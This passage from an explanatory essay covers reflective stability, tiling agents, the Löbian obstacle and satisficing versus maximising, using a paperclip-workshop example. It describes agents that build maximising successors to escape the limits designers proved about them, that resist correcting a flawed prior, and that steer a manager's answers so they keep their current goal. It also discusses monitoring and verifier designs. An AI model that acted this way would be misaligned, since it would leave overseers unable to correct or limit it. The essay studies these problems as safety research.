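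Another of his conditions is that other agents care only about what the agent decides, not about its internal structure. The theorem's corresponding assumption is that beliefs are modification-independent, which fails whenever someone reads the agent's code and responds to it. The rival who inspects a utility function for signs of vengefulness does this, as does the superintelligence that rewards people for choosing alphabetically. This assumption is hard to satisfy for software that other parties can copy and examine.

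Armstrong also excluded social pressure on the agent to become something different. Suppose the only suppliers of wire refuse to sell to any agent that does not value staples as much as paperclips. Without wire, the workshop agent makes nothing. If it changes its goal, it will divide its time and make perhaps five paperclips an hour, so the change scores higher on its original function. The agent's new goal depends on what the suppliers demand, and Armstrong doubted that cases involving adversaries and social pressure have a tidy stable solution. Acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by predicting one another, may give an agent similar reasons to adopt part of another's goal.

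Lack of self-trust is a different kind of obstacle. An agent may be confident that a successor shares its goal but unable to establish that the successor reasons soundly, especially if the successor is more intelligent. An agent may also doubt that the successor shares its goal. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a system that has copied itself will usually still try to survive, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its utility function than of anyone else's.

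A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that an agent may knowingly accept some risk to its goal. For example, an upgrade might double output from nine paperclips an hour to eighteen but have a one in ten chance of turning the agent into a staple-maker. The expected output is 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 paperclips an hour, so a paperclip maximiser would install the upgrade, as it would at any risk below one half. If ten such upgrades become available one after another, each is worth installing, but the chance that the agent still wants paperclips after all ten is only about 35 per cent.

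Armstrong thought the result was somewhat stronger in the other direction. An agent that does not maximise expected utility is under pressure to turn itself into one that behaves as though it did, because a series of trades can otherwise leave it poorer for no gain. The pressure depends on how many related decisions the agent faces, and an agent that makes only one decision faces none. The function it ends up maximising may differ from the one that roughly described it before, so an agent that becomes a maximiser may not keep its goal.

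### Imperfect agents and repeated rewrites

The test for goal-consistent behaviour compares whole policies. Armstrong described an idealised agent that would pass it by making an "ultra choice", a single decision among all possible ways of responding to all possible inputs. Real agents cannot do this because their memory and computing power are limited. One might still hope that a nearly rational agent would do only negligible damage to its goal.

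Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found that this depends on the agent's kind of imperfection. They used the model of Everitt and colleagues and considered four imperfections, each with an error of at most ε. The loss at step t is the value still attainable from then on minus the value the agent will obtain. They do not discount this loss back to the first step. The table gives the worst case for each imperfection.

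| Imperfection | Meaning | Largest loss at step t | Grows with time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimisation | The agent's choice is worth up to ε less than the best one | The smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ) | Yes, exponentially, up to the maximum |
| Inaccurate utility function | The utility of a step is wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | No |
| Inaccurate beliefs | The probabilities of percepts are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | No |
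| Excessive discounting | The agent's discount factor is lower than the correct one | Depends only on the two discount factors | No |

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent can obtain at most 10. It loses at most 0.2 if each step's utility is wrong by up to 0.01, and at most about 1.65 if its probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01. These losses stay bounded because the agent still optimises perfectly given its slightly mistaken utilities or probabilities. It will not adopt a successor it judges to be worse, so rewriting itself does not add to the original error.

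An agent that optimises imperfectly has no such protection. Suppose its choice at the first step can be worth up to 0.1 less than the best one. It could then choose a line of successors that work perfectly for 44 steps and do nothing useful afterwards. By step 45, the agent has lost everything that was still attainable. But with a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, when valued from the first step, which is within the permitted error. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same error would take nearly 700 steps to have this effect, so the danger arrives sooner for agents that discount more heavily.

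Whether such an agent has abandoned its goal depends on how we interpret the discount factor. If the agent values later paperclips less, it has lost at most 0.1 by its original utility function and has nearly passed the test. Tětek and colleagues think it more likely that designers would care about the distant future themselves but use discounting because planning that far ahead takes too much computation. In that case, the agent can fail the designers completely even though it meets its formal objective almost perfectly.

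They also suggest correcting the theorem for perfectly rational agents, which they say holds with probability 1 but not in every case. A successor could act badly after a percept that the agent gave zero probability, since this would not reduce the agent's expected utility. The original model gives every percept positive probability, which appears to exclude such cases.

The exponential losses are worst cases, and an agent whose errors are usually much smaller than the limit might do far better. Tětek and colleagues also assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody corrects it. An agent that knew how unreliable its choices were might be more reluctant to rewrite itself, but its reasoning about that would be open to the same errors.

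## Proving that a successor can be trusted

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents reject a bad successor because they can work out what it would do after every percept. An agent usually cannot do this for a successor that reasons better than it does. If it could predict every choice the successor would make, it could make those choices itself and would have little reason to build the successor.

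An agent can have good grounds for approving a successor even when it cannot predict exactly what the successor will do. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would be good at it. Vingean reflection is reasoning of this kind about a system much like oneself. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who held that authors cannot say exactly what a character cleverer than themselves would do.

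The workshop agent therefore needs to base its approval on something like "whatever the successor does, it will first have checked that the action makes enough paperclips". It cannot rely on a specific prediction such as "the successor will run the slow machine at ten o'clock". In the formal theory, the successor's actions appear only in general statements, which begin "for every action" or "there is an action".

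### Agents that act only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formalised the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A set of properties "tiles" if agents that have it are not motivated to change it, so it repeats from one generation to the next like tiles across a floor.

Their simplest agent has a goal G, which the world either meets or fails to meet, and a formal system T, which consists of axioms and rules of inference. The agent takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b leads to G:

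Take b only if T ⊢ (b → G)

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". Suppose G is "the workshop makes at least nine paperclips every day". If the agent proves that a plan for the slow machine achieves G, it may adopt the plan without checking whether the fast machine would make more. We assume that if it finds no proof for any new plan, it uses an old one that is known to work.

This agent is a satisficer in Simon's original sense because it accepts any action that provably leads to a satisfactory outcome. It uses no probabilities, so it is not an expected-utility satisficer. G could be "expected utility is at least nine", but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered only a crude extension to probabilities and left open what criterion a probabilistic agent should use.

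A threshold makes the mathematics easier in two ways. First, a satisficer only has to prove that one action meets the threshold, whereas a maximiser must prove that its action is at least as good as every alternative, including actions it will never take and successors it will never build. Second, a threshold passes easily to a successor. If the successor adopts only plans that make nine paperclips a day, building it will lead to nine paperclips a day, whichever plan it adopts. A maximiser cannot reason so simply, because even if its successor picks the best plan it can find, a slightly different successor might have found a better one.

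The same leniency lets a satisficer approve maximisers, but the proof-based satisficer turns out to have trouble approving even another satisficer.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose the workshop agent considers handing over to a faster program with the same goal and the same formal system. It might reason as follows:

1. The new program takes an action b only if T proves that b leads to G.
2. If T proves that b leads to G, then b does lead to G.
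3. Therefore, whatever the new program does will lead to G.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the program's code. The second line is harder, because the agent must prove it in T. Writing □φ for "T proves φ", it needs this for every action b:

T ⊢ □(b → G) → (b → G)

This looks harmless, since anyone who relies on T presumably thinks that what it proves is true. But the logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that applies to any formal system capable of a modest amount of arithmetic:

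If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

In words, if T proves that φ is true provided T proves it, then T already proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". A standard technique for constructing self-referring sentences supplies one for any φ. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. The argument then has four steps:

- If T proves ψ, it also proves that it proves ψ, because it can check the proof. Combining this with the meaning of ψ, it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
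- Adding the assumption gives T ⊢ □ψ → φ.
- But "□ψ → φ" is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and therefore also proves □ψ.
- From □ψ and □ψ → φ, T proves φ.

If φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a system of this kind is inconsistent if it proves its own consistency.

Now let b be "sell all the machines for scrap". Suppose the agent can prove in T that if T proves this plan will lead to nine paperclips a day, then it will. Löb's theorem implies that T already proves the plan will lead to nine paperclips a day. The same holds for every other action. An agent that could complete the argument for its successor would therefore have a proof in favour of every action, and its criterion would exclude none of them. So if T is useful for choosing actions, the agent cannot complete the argument. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

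The agent can still make some changes despite this obstacle. If it can foresee that the new program will simply run the slow machine, it can prove that this makes nine paperclips without assuming anything about T's reliability. It can also buy a faster machine or learn a quicker way to schedule its work, provided it can prove that the result meets its goal. The obstacle arises when the agent hands decisions to a reasoner whose conclusions it must accept without knowing what they will be.

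### A line of weaker successors

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ together with the axioms "if T₀ proves φ, then φ", one for each sentence φ. Let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁ can prove that whatever a T₀ agent does will lead to G, because T₁'s axioms guarantee that T₀ is reliable. Löb's theorem does not apply, since the added axioms are about proofs in T₀, not proofs in T₁.

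The successor has one fewer level of trust to pass on:

T₃ → T₂ → T₁ → T₀ → no further approval

If the workshop agent began with T₁₀₀ and replaced its program daily, it would reach T₀ after a hundred days. The last program could still run the machines, but it could not approve a successor of its own kind whose actions it could not foresee. Starting at a higher level only postpones this. Logicians can extend the hierarchy beyond the finite levels, but any descent through it still ends after finitely many steps.

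Designers want each generation to be more capable than the last, but here each generation can prove less. A later program might still do better in practice if it finds useful proofs faster. But "acts only on proofs in T₁₀₀" is not a reflectively consistent property for an agent that must approve successors in this way, because it can approve only successors that use weaker systems.

### Partial solutions

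One solution in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper uses an infinite sequence of formal systems, each of which can prove that the next can be trusted. In one version, each system contains a countdown to the first contradiction in standard set theory. If set theory contained a contradiction, the countdown would determine how many more generations could be trusted. Mathematicians believe there is no contradiction. If they are right, the countdown never runs out, but none of the systems can prove that it never will.

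In this version, each system proves only that the next is consistent. That is enough for goals that require something never to go wrong, at least in a workshop predictable enough to simulate. Suppose the next system proved that the workshop would never miss its daily nine paperclips, but the workshop was in fact going to miss them on day 400. The next system could also prove that the failure happens, by simulating the first 400 days, so it would be inconsistent. But a consistent system can still prove a false claim that something will happen eventually, because no finite calculation can refute a claim with no deadline.

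Another solution, due to Fallenstein and known as parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same system. The system includes a number κ whose value it does not specify, and it trusts its own proofs in a slightly weakened form:

If κ > 0 and T ⊢ φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

When a successor proves a statement about κ, its predecessor can therefore conclude the same statement about κ − 1. The system must be unable to prove that κ is greater than 0, because otherwise Löb's theorem would produce a contradiction. As a result, an agent using the system can guarantee only that it will achieve its goal if κ is large enough, and a longer chain of successors requires a larger κ.

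Letting agents trust their successors completely would be dangerous, as Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows. Suppose an agent's goal is for someone to press a button, on any day. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will act only in ways that provably lead to the button being pressed. If it fully trusts tomorrow's proofs, it can prove that waiting is acceptable, so it waits. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. A deadline removes the problem, because the agent that acts on the last day cannot pass the task on. The satisficing criterion contributes to the paradox, since it accepts any action that eventually achieves the goal. A maximiser that valued an earlier press more highly would have a reason to press the button today.

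Fallenstein and Soares discussed these difficulties in *Vingean Reflection*. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the paper, says the aim is to make an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even if they are far more intelligent than it is. The paper uses a design that divides the agent into two parts. A "suggester" looks for actions and for proofs that they are acceptable, by any method, and a much simpler "verifier" checks each proof and blocks any action whose proof fails. The agent can replace its suggester with a cleverer one that nobody understands, because the same verifier still checks every action. But if it wants to replace the verifier with another of equal strength, it faces the Löbian obstacle again.

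### From proofs to probabilities

Real agents rarely have proofs about the world, which raises the question of whether the obstacle remains when they reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, credits Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

Suppose an expected-utility satisficer has a threshold of nine paperclips. It knows that its successor will adopt a plan only if the successor expects at least nine paperclips from it. If the successor starts from the same probabilities and merely observes more, the rules of probability imply that the agent's present expectation is the average of the expectations the successor might have after seeing the new evidence. If each of these is at least nine, the average is too, and the agent can approve the successor without knowing which plan it will adopt.

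The argument covers a successor that knows more, but not one that reasons better from the same evidence. Standard probability theory assumes that the agent has already drawn every logical consequence of what it knows, so extra thinking could teach it nothing. Theorists also needed a way for a probabilistic agent to represent itself, and researchers at MIRI found one using reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that let a program look ahead to the output of any program, including its own. *Seeking Collaborators* points out that these oracles do not solve the problem of Vingean reflection, because it is easy to trust an agent when one can foresee its every action.

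*Understanding Trust* proves its results for maximisers that follow updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and refusing has an expected value of zero. A causal decision theorist refuses once it sees heads, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself to pay, whereas an updateless agent would pay without being rewritten.

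If the agent chooses its whole policy at once, the proof is short. Any policy that includes self-modification has the same outward behaviour as some policy that does not. In a fair environment, which responds only to outward behaviour, the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and his co-authors found this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every decision in advance, so the agent never has to trust a later decision it did not foresee.

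They therefore also considered an agent that chooses each action separately, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If r is the probability it assigns to the other choice being red, pressing green has an expected value of $10 × (1 − r) and pressing red has an expected value of $5 × r. Red looks better if r is above two-thirds, so a pessimistic agent could end up with $5 instead of $10 and would benefit from rewriting itself.

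Their main theorem excludes such cases by assumption. It also assumes that the environment is fair, that the agent knows its own decision rule, and that each self-modification changes only one choice in one situation and cannot trigger another modification. The last assumption, Faith in Joint Argmax, is harder to accept. It requires the agent to value its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the best action. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that it almost violates the requirement that the agent cannot foresee its successor's choices.

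Even with these assumptions, the theorem shows only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. It may be indifferent between staying as it is and becoming something else that scores equally well. In the terms used here, the result is about reflective consistency and does not settle whether the agent is reflectively stable.

### The problem in 2025 and 2026

In the discussion beneath *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski wrote that he had "lost interest in the Löbian approach", which is proof-based, because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than require a proof about each action.

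A reader asked whether designers could avoid much of the difficulty by keeping one level of the learning algorithm fixed, so that the system could become very capable without rewriting itself completely. Demski replied that when nobody knows what algorithm a system has learned, designers cannot rule out agents inside it that have their own views on self-improvement. Keeping part of the program fixed would help only if designers could also limit what the rest of it might do.

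Demski's own approach still needs a theory of agents that have not finished thinking. The leading candidate is logical induction, a framework from MIRI in which an agent assigns probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet settled and gradually removes inconsistencies that are easy to exploit. It is hard to combine with updateless decision theory, because an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. *Understanding Trust* suggests further conditions that might solve this, but offers them as conjectures. Demski also reports a limited tiling result for logical induction by a colleague. When he wrote *Seeking Collaborators* in 2024, he knew of nobody else still working on tiling.

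*Communication & Trust*, a follow-up paper from 2025, drops the earlier model's unrealistic assumption that self-modifying actions form a separate class and always work as intended. Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) explains that the new model lets any action have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, as with the Mars rover. He calls this an incremental improvement.

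*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated note, claims to weaken the most doubtful assumption of the main theorem. If the agent's estimate of its later choice is wrong by at most ε, then self-modification can look at most ε better than leaving itself alone. The note then argues that a learning agent's errors shrink towards zero on average if the environment has a suitable structure or the agent keeps trying every combination of actions. Its proofs need independent checking. Even if they are correct, the agent could still occasionally make a large mistake while its average error approaches zero, and one mistaken self-modification could be permanent. The note also leaves open the case in which a successor forms its beliefs separately from its predecessor, which is usual when an agent builds a new agent.

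On his page at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, Demski's description of his current research still refers to "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another (*Abram Demski*). The recent theorems also concern agents that maximise, so they do not show whether a satisficer can approve a successor that thinks better than it does. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski hoped to extend the theory to agents that optimise only mildly, but he presented this as a direction for research, without a theorem.

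## Why the analysis of advanced agents assumes reflective stability

Theorists look for agents that tile because they want to prove things about an advanced agent that will still be true after it has changed itself. Their case for concentrating on reflective stability has two premises and a conclusion:

- An advanced agent will be able to change itself or build successors, and at some point it will.
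- A conclusion that depends on one of the agent's properties loses its support once the agent gives up that property.
- So a conclusion that is meant to last must depend on properties that the agent and its successors keep, which means reflectively stable ones.

This argument is about method and does not predict that advanced agents will be stable. An agent might discard many of its properties early on, but a theorist needs to know which ones it keeps to describe the later agent.

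### What a proof about a satisficer still covers

Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an agent whose task is to paint one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A maximiser with this utility function prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, so it would turn all the matter it could reach into pink cars if that made success even slightly more likely. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 can accept an ordinary plan, such as painting one car with a tin of paint.

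Suppose the designers prove two things about this satisficer. It adopts only options that it estimates have at least a 95 per cent chance of producing a pink car. It also never uses more than five litres of paint, because it examines its options in order of paint use, starting with the least, and stops at the first that meets the threshold. The satisficer then discovers that it could build a maximiser. Writing a program uses no paint, so the satisficer examines this option first and adopts it.

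The guarantee about the pink car still holds. The satisficer took the maximiser's future actions into account when it estimated the chance of success, so if the estimate was sound, there will probably be a pink car. The guarantee about paint still holds for the satisficer, which used none, but it doesn't limit the maximiser. The designers wanted to limit how much paint anyone would use on the task, but their proof covered only how one program chooses.

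This can happen without the satisficer replacing itself completely. Arbital notes that at many steps in its reasoning, an agent could take the highest-ranked solution as easily as a random good one.

### Agents that cannot or will not change themselves

According to Everitt and colleagues, any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile actuators, such as arms and fingers, can in principle modify itself. Designers might still prevent a powerful agent from doing so. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a system that is built from algorithms people understand, runs on a very large computing cluster under continuous monitoring, and does not extensively rewrite itself. Many problems of reflective stability would be much simpler for such a system. However, its designers would give up the unknown gains from self-improvement, so a less careful competitor might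 reach the same capability first.

Designers cannot ensure that an agent never changes how it thinks just by intending to build it that way. Humans cannot rewrite their brains, but they wanted to do arithmetic differently, so they built calculators. An agent that would prefer to reason differently has the same motive to build such devices, and even constant supervision might miss some of them. Whether the agent keeps its way of thinking therefore depends partly on whether it approves of it, which is a question about reflective stability.

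A commenter on the entry saw no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems designing other AI systems. The commenter argued that if people can control one year's systems, using them to help design the next year's does not make the new ones much harder to control. If a system is already building things that nobody wants, control has failed before any successor exists. The reply was that systems may become good at design without becoming any help with control. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, improved itself somewhat, but Lenat had to deal with every problem of control himself.

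An agent may also decline to improve itself even if it can. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable system threatens the agent that builds it for the same reasons it threatens people. Suppose a paperclip agent's utility function counts only the clips the agent itself makes. If the agent copies this function into a more capable successor, the successor will count only its own clips and will compete with its maker for wire. The agent could try to avoid this by having both programs serve a shared function, or by rewriting its own code, but Salib thinks it would still face most of the difficulties people face in aligning AI.

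Whether an agent improves itself would then depend on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and ensuring that an improved version shares its goals. An agent that can recognise the danger but not yet remove it has reason to wait. Salib therefore predicts that progress would pause at roughly human level if AI systems could decide, and he expects them to cooperate well enough to avoid an arms race.

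This reasoning applies best to agents that have a lot to lose. A paperclip maximiser will accept a considerable risk to its goal if it expects an upgrade to produce enough extra paperclips, and a satisficer will accept any upgrade that leaves its expected utility above the threshold. Even an agent that refuses to become more capable might change its threshold or its tie-breaking rule, because neither change necessarily creates a more capable rival.

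There may be a limit to how much of itself an agent can change. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) notes that people often treat self-modification as part of what makes a system superintelligent, but argues that every modification is relative to something outside that modification. In Perrier's formal model, the usual structure of self-reference collapses if the modification extends to that outside element too.

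### Analysing an agent that will change

An unstable property can support conclusions about a limited period. If a satisficer needs a month to write a maximiser, a proof about satisficers holds for that month, which may be long enough for its users. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* defends a similar approach. It distinguishes reflective alignment, in which an AI system would keep the intended values however long it reflected on them, from unreflective alignment, in which it keeps them only up to some amount of reflection. Unreflective alignment comes in degrees and seems easier to achieve, because designers do not have to choose the values as precisely. However, some thoughts would make the system abandon its values, so designers have to prevent it from having those thoughts.

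It may be difficult to stop an agent that carries out long tasks from reflecting on its values. Such an agent has to know when to drop a failing approach and return to its larger aim to choose another. Ideally, it reconsiders whenever doing so would change what it does next. If it learns this as a general habit, it may apply it to its reasons for following instructions. It would then reflect on any values that would not survive reflection, because doing so would change its actions, and it would lose those values. The post presents this as an uncertain argument with four steps, all of which have to hold. Humans are a counterexample, at least at their own level of intelligence. They readily give up on a proof technique or a search for a light switch, but they often fail to reconsider their larger priorities when they should.

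In *TsviBT's Shortform*, TsviBT expects an agent's properties to disappear even if the agent never deliberates about a successor. TsviBT argues that a highly capable mind has a source of knowledge that involves deep change. On this view, so much change implies strong goal-directed forces acting on every part of the mind, and a property will not last unless something makes it last. The step from knowledge to deep change is the easiest to doubt, since an agent can learn a lot by updating its probabilities under a fixed rule.

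Theorists can also study where an agent's changes lead. The line of satisficers that choose their successors by tossing a coin, for example, will almost certainly end in maximisers. This conclusion is lasting even though the first agent's satisficing is unstable. It still depends on a stable property of the agent's descendants, which is that maximisers in that line build only maximisers.

Every agent has some stable property. Let R be the set of designs that the agent could reach through any chain of approved successors, including its present design. If a design belongs to R, every successor it approves also belongs to R, so belonging to R is stable. For the satisficer in the workshop with three candidate programs, R contains satisficers and the paperclip maximiser but not the program that makes only staples. A theorist can therefore rule out the staple program as an approved successor. If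 R contained almost every possible design, we could predict almost nothing from its stability. The designs in R might also replace one another in a circle, so that the agent never settled on one.

The reflective stability of a design does not guarantee that any real process will produce it. A causal decision theorist that rewrites itself becomes a patched version of its original design, not an updateless agent, so results about updateless agents do not apply to it. A proof that a design would keep its properties gives us no reason to think that training will produce that design.

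Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that agents will build successors but doubts that theorists need to solve the problem in advance. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an agent that shares our values and estimates things as well as we do. The agent can estimate how good the outcome would be if a certain successor existed, just as it estimates other quantities. If it does not predictably misjudge such quantities, it will value the successor correctly.

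Even small risks would add up over billions of changes, but Christiano argues that the relevant number is at most in the tens. He reasons that ten improvements of 30 per cent each would already make a system more than thirteen times as efficient (1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8), by which time the original work would be obsolete. If each of the ten carried a 1 per cent risk of a serious hidden fault, the total risk would be about 10 per cent. He expects designers to reduce this further by having each version watch its successor at work.

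His argument deals with mistakes in judgement, but a satisficer can approve a maximiser without making a mistake, because the maximiser does clear the threshold. He also starts with an agent that shares our values, but an agent with different values could use equally good judgement to preserve its own.

### Settings that do not correct themselves

Utility functions are the standard example of what Arbital calls a reflectively consistent degree of freedom. Despite the name, the idea is closer to reflective stability than to reflective consistency, because an agent with a given setting will, other things being equal, choose only successors with the same setting.

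A designer who requires stability can therefore rule out some agents, such as a satisficer that would accept a maximiser as its successor, or a causal decision theorist that expects to meet a predictor. But the designer cannot use stability to choose between maximisers of paperclips, staples and human happiness. Each would try to keep its own goal, so knowing that an agent is stable does not tell us which goal it has.

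Greater intelligence also does not ensure that an agent knows which side effects to avoid. A sufficiently capable agent will learn general relativity even if its designers never understood it, because it can work the theory out from observations. Suppose the designers tell the agent to cure cancer without bad side effects. Which effects count as bad depends on what people value, and there may be no simple description of them for the agent to discover, however much chemistry it learns, so the designers have to supply that information.

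A flawed prior can persist in the same way. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands something small and promises an enormous reward, such as 10²⁰ paperclips in return for one. If the agent's prior gives the promise a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the expected reward is 100,000 paperclips, so the agent hands over the one it has been asked for. Most people would regard this as a fault, but the agent evaluates any correction with the same prior and expects the correction to leave it with fewer paperclips. Arbital gives this persistence as one reason why MIRI studied decision theory rather than computer vision, where mistakes tend to disappear as a system improves.

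Christiano thinks that standards of reasoning, at least, are less likely to become locked in. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he argues that an agent that wants accurate predictions will provisionally accept whatever patterns of reasoning produce them, including the laws of arithmetic. The argument is plausible where the agent can check its predictions. But it does not apply to a utility function, which makes no predictions, and it offers little help with Pascal's mugging, which involves outcomes so improbable that the agent may never see one.

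### Leaving the corrections to the system

Christiano proposed, in a comment on Arbital's entry about degrees of freedom, that designers build a system that defers to the settings people would endorse on reflection. He thought this more promising than choosing every setting in advance, because designers already need similar techniques to make a system defer to people about values. He also doubted that the system's provisional prior and decision theory would cause a disaster in the meantime, especially in "act-based" agents, which choose each act by predicting what people would want. The problems of blackmail and Pascal's mugging did not seem to arise for these agents.

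The objection that such a system might learn too simple a rule was partly about Pascal's mugging. In an example from the fuller discussion on Arbital, the system learns something like adding up everyone's welfare and goes wrong when someone promises an astronomically large benefit. Designers who had never heard of Pascal's mugging would not know to test for this. Christiano answered that his proposal did not assume superintelligence and that he felt just as confident about it for existing machine learning systems. The disagreement was about whether predicting human judgement solves the problem or moves it into the model that makes the predictions.

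A system that learns its values while working must act on the values it has so far, and *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) warns that these can bias what it learns next. Suppose the workshop agent currently values paperclips and will adopt whatever goal its manager's answers imply. If it asks "What should we make?", the manager may say staples. If it asks "Should we finish the paperclip orders first?", the manager will probably say yes. An agent that can predict both answers has a reason to ask only the second question.

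In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong describes a structure shared by some of Christiano's designs and several other processes, including agents turning themselves into maximisers, agents building dangerously different successors, and reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and judgements until the two agree. Each process ends at a state that has no further tendency to change, and whether a state qualifies depends only on its own standards. The starting values influence where the process goes but are not part of the test for stopping. Many states can pass this test, including very bad ones.

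Errors tend to end such a process of reflection too early, because once it reaches a stable state it stays there. Armstrong gives the example of reconciling the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. Balancing the two is harder than dropping one, and once one is dropped, nothing remains to bring it back. If each stage of reflection carried a 1 per cent chance of losing a particular value, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred stages.

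A self-correcting system stops correcting itself when it finds nothing that people would want it to correct. This may be because its settings are right, or because its model of people has lost something they care about. Asking actual people can provide an outside check, although the system may influence their answers. If it instead defers to what people would say after long reflection, it has to predict their verdict with its own model, so an error in the model can also hide the need for a correction.

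Armstrong sorts the remedies into four classes. Designers can reduce errors along the way, as research on tiling tries to do, or specify the right values at the start. They can also keep the system close to its starting point, for example by limiting its impact, or identify the features of bad end states and try to avoid them. One commenter suggested forbidding any correction that makes the system's morality simpler, so that it could not resolve a conflict by dropping a value. Another pointed out that greater consistency can mean less complexity, since a person with separate moral rules for people of different races would have a simpler morality after adopting one set of rules for everyone.

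Other commenters doubted that the process should have an end. Human values have always changed with circumstances, and there may be no set of values that is both good and stable. Designers would then have to decide what kinds of change are acceptable instead of aiming for a final state. Someone replied that a morality that is not self-consistent is unstable under general self-improvement, so an improving agent would find it hard to leave its inconsistencies unresolved.

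## What satisficing means and which problems of maximising it avoids

Whether a satisficer would stay a satisficer depends on how we define the word. It can mean an agent that follows Simon's rule for stopping a search, one that applies Armstrong's threshold on expected utility, or one that maximises a utility function that stops rising at a certain level. These agents can choose very differently among the same gambles.

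### Stopping a search

Like Simon's satisficer, a maximiser may stop searching early, if it expects further search to use up more than it gains. Suppose the workshop agent tests plans one at a time, and each test uses half a paperclip's worth of wire. Its best plan so far makes nine paperclips, and it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the next will make eleven. Another test has an expected gain of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 paperclips but uses 0.5 paperclips' worth of wire, so a maximiser that counts the wire stops. An agent that follows Simon's rule with a target of nine also stops, but only because nine meets its target. Schmidtz (1992) points out in *Rationality within Reason* that the two rules require different information even when they stop at the same place. In this example, only the maximiser has to estimate the chance that the next plan will be better.

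A satisficer's target may include several conditions. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes someone who wants a hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This person books the first room that meets all four conditions. A $149 room is as acceptable as a $1 room, and a room without breakfast is unacceptable even if the saving would pay for the best breakfast in town.

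A satisficer's target can be extreme. Schmidtz gives the example of a person who will settle for nothing less than being a millionaire by thirty. A satisficer that requires 10⁵⁰ paperclips has an equally extreme target, and its willingness to stop there would do little to make it safe.

A maximiser with limited time could search by satisficing and choose the threshold that gives the highest average payoff. In the simplest model in *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025), a searcher tries a random strategy in each round until one gives a payoff above its threshold, and then keeps that strategy. Payoffs follow a bell curve with a mean of zero. A searcher that accepts anything keeps its first strategy, and one that accepts nothing keeps trying new ones for ever, so both average zero. Between these extremes, the average payoff rises to a peak and then falls as the threshold increases.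 Over ten rounds, if the standard deviation is 1, the average payoff per round is about 0.64 with a threshold of 0, 0.73 with a threshold of 1, and only 0.02 with a threshold of 3.

*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) rejects the view that satisficing is merely a way to approximate maximising with less effort, because a satisficer behaves differently once it has reached its target. It cites foraging studies in which animals that expect to find too little food tend to prefer variable sources, while animals that expect to find enough tend to prefer reliable ones. But a maximiser could show the same pattern. Suppose an animal needs nine berries to survive the night, and its utility is 1 if it survives and 0 if it starves. If one bush reliably gives eight berries and another is equally likely to give sixteen or none, the animal should choose the variable bush. If the reliable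 bush gives ten, the animal should choose that one.

### Capping the utility function

*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) models Simon's target with a function that is 1 above a reference point and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises the expected value of this function maximises its probability of getting an outcome above the reference point.

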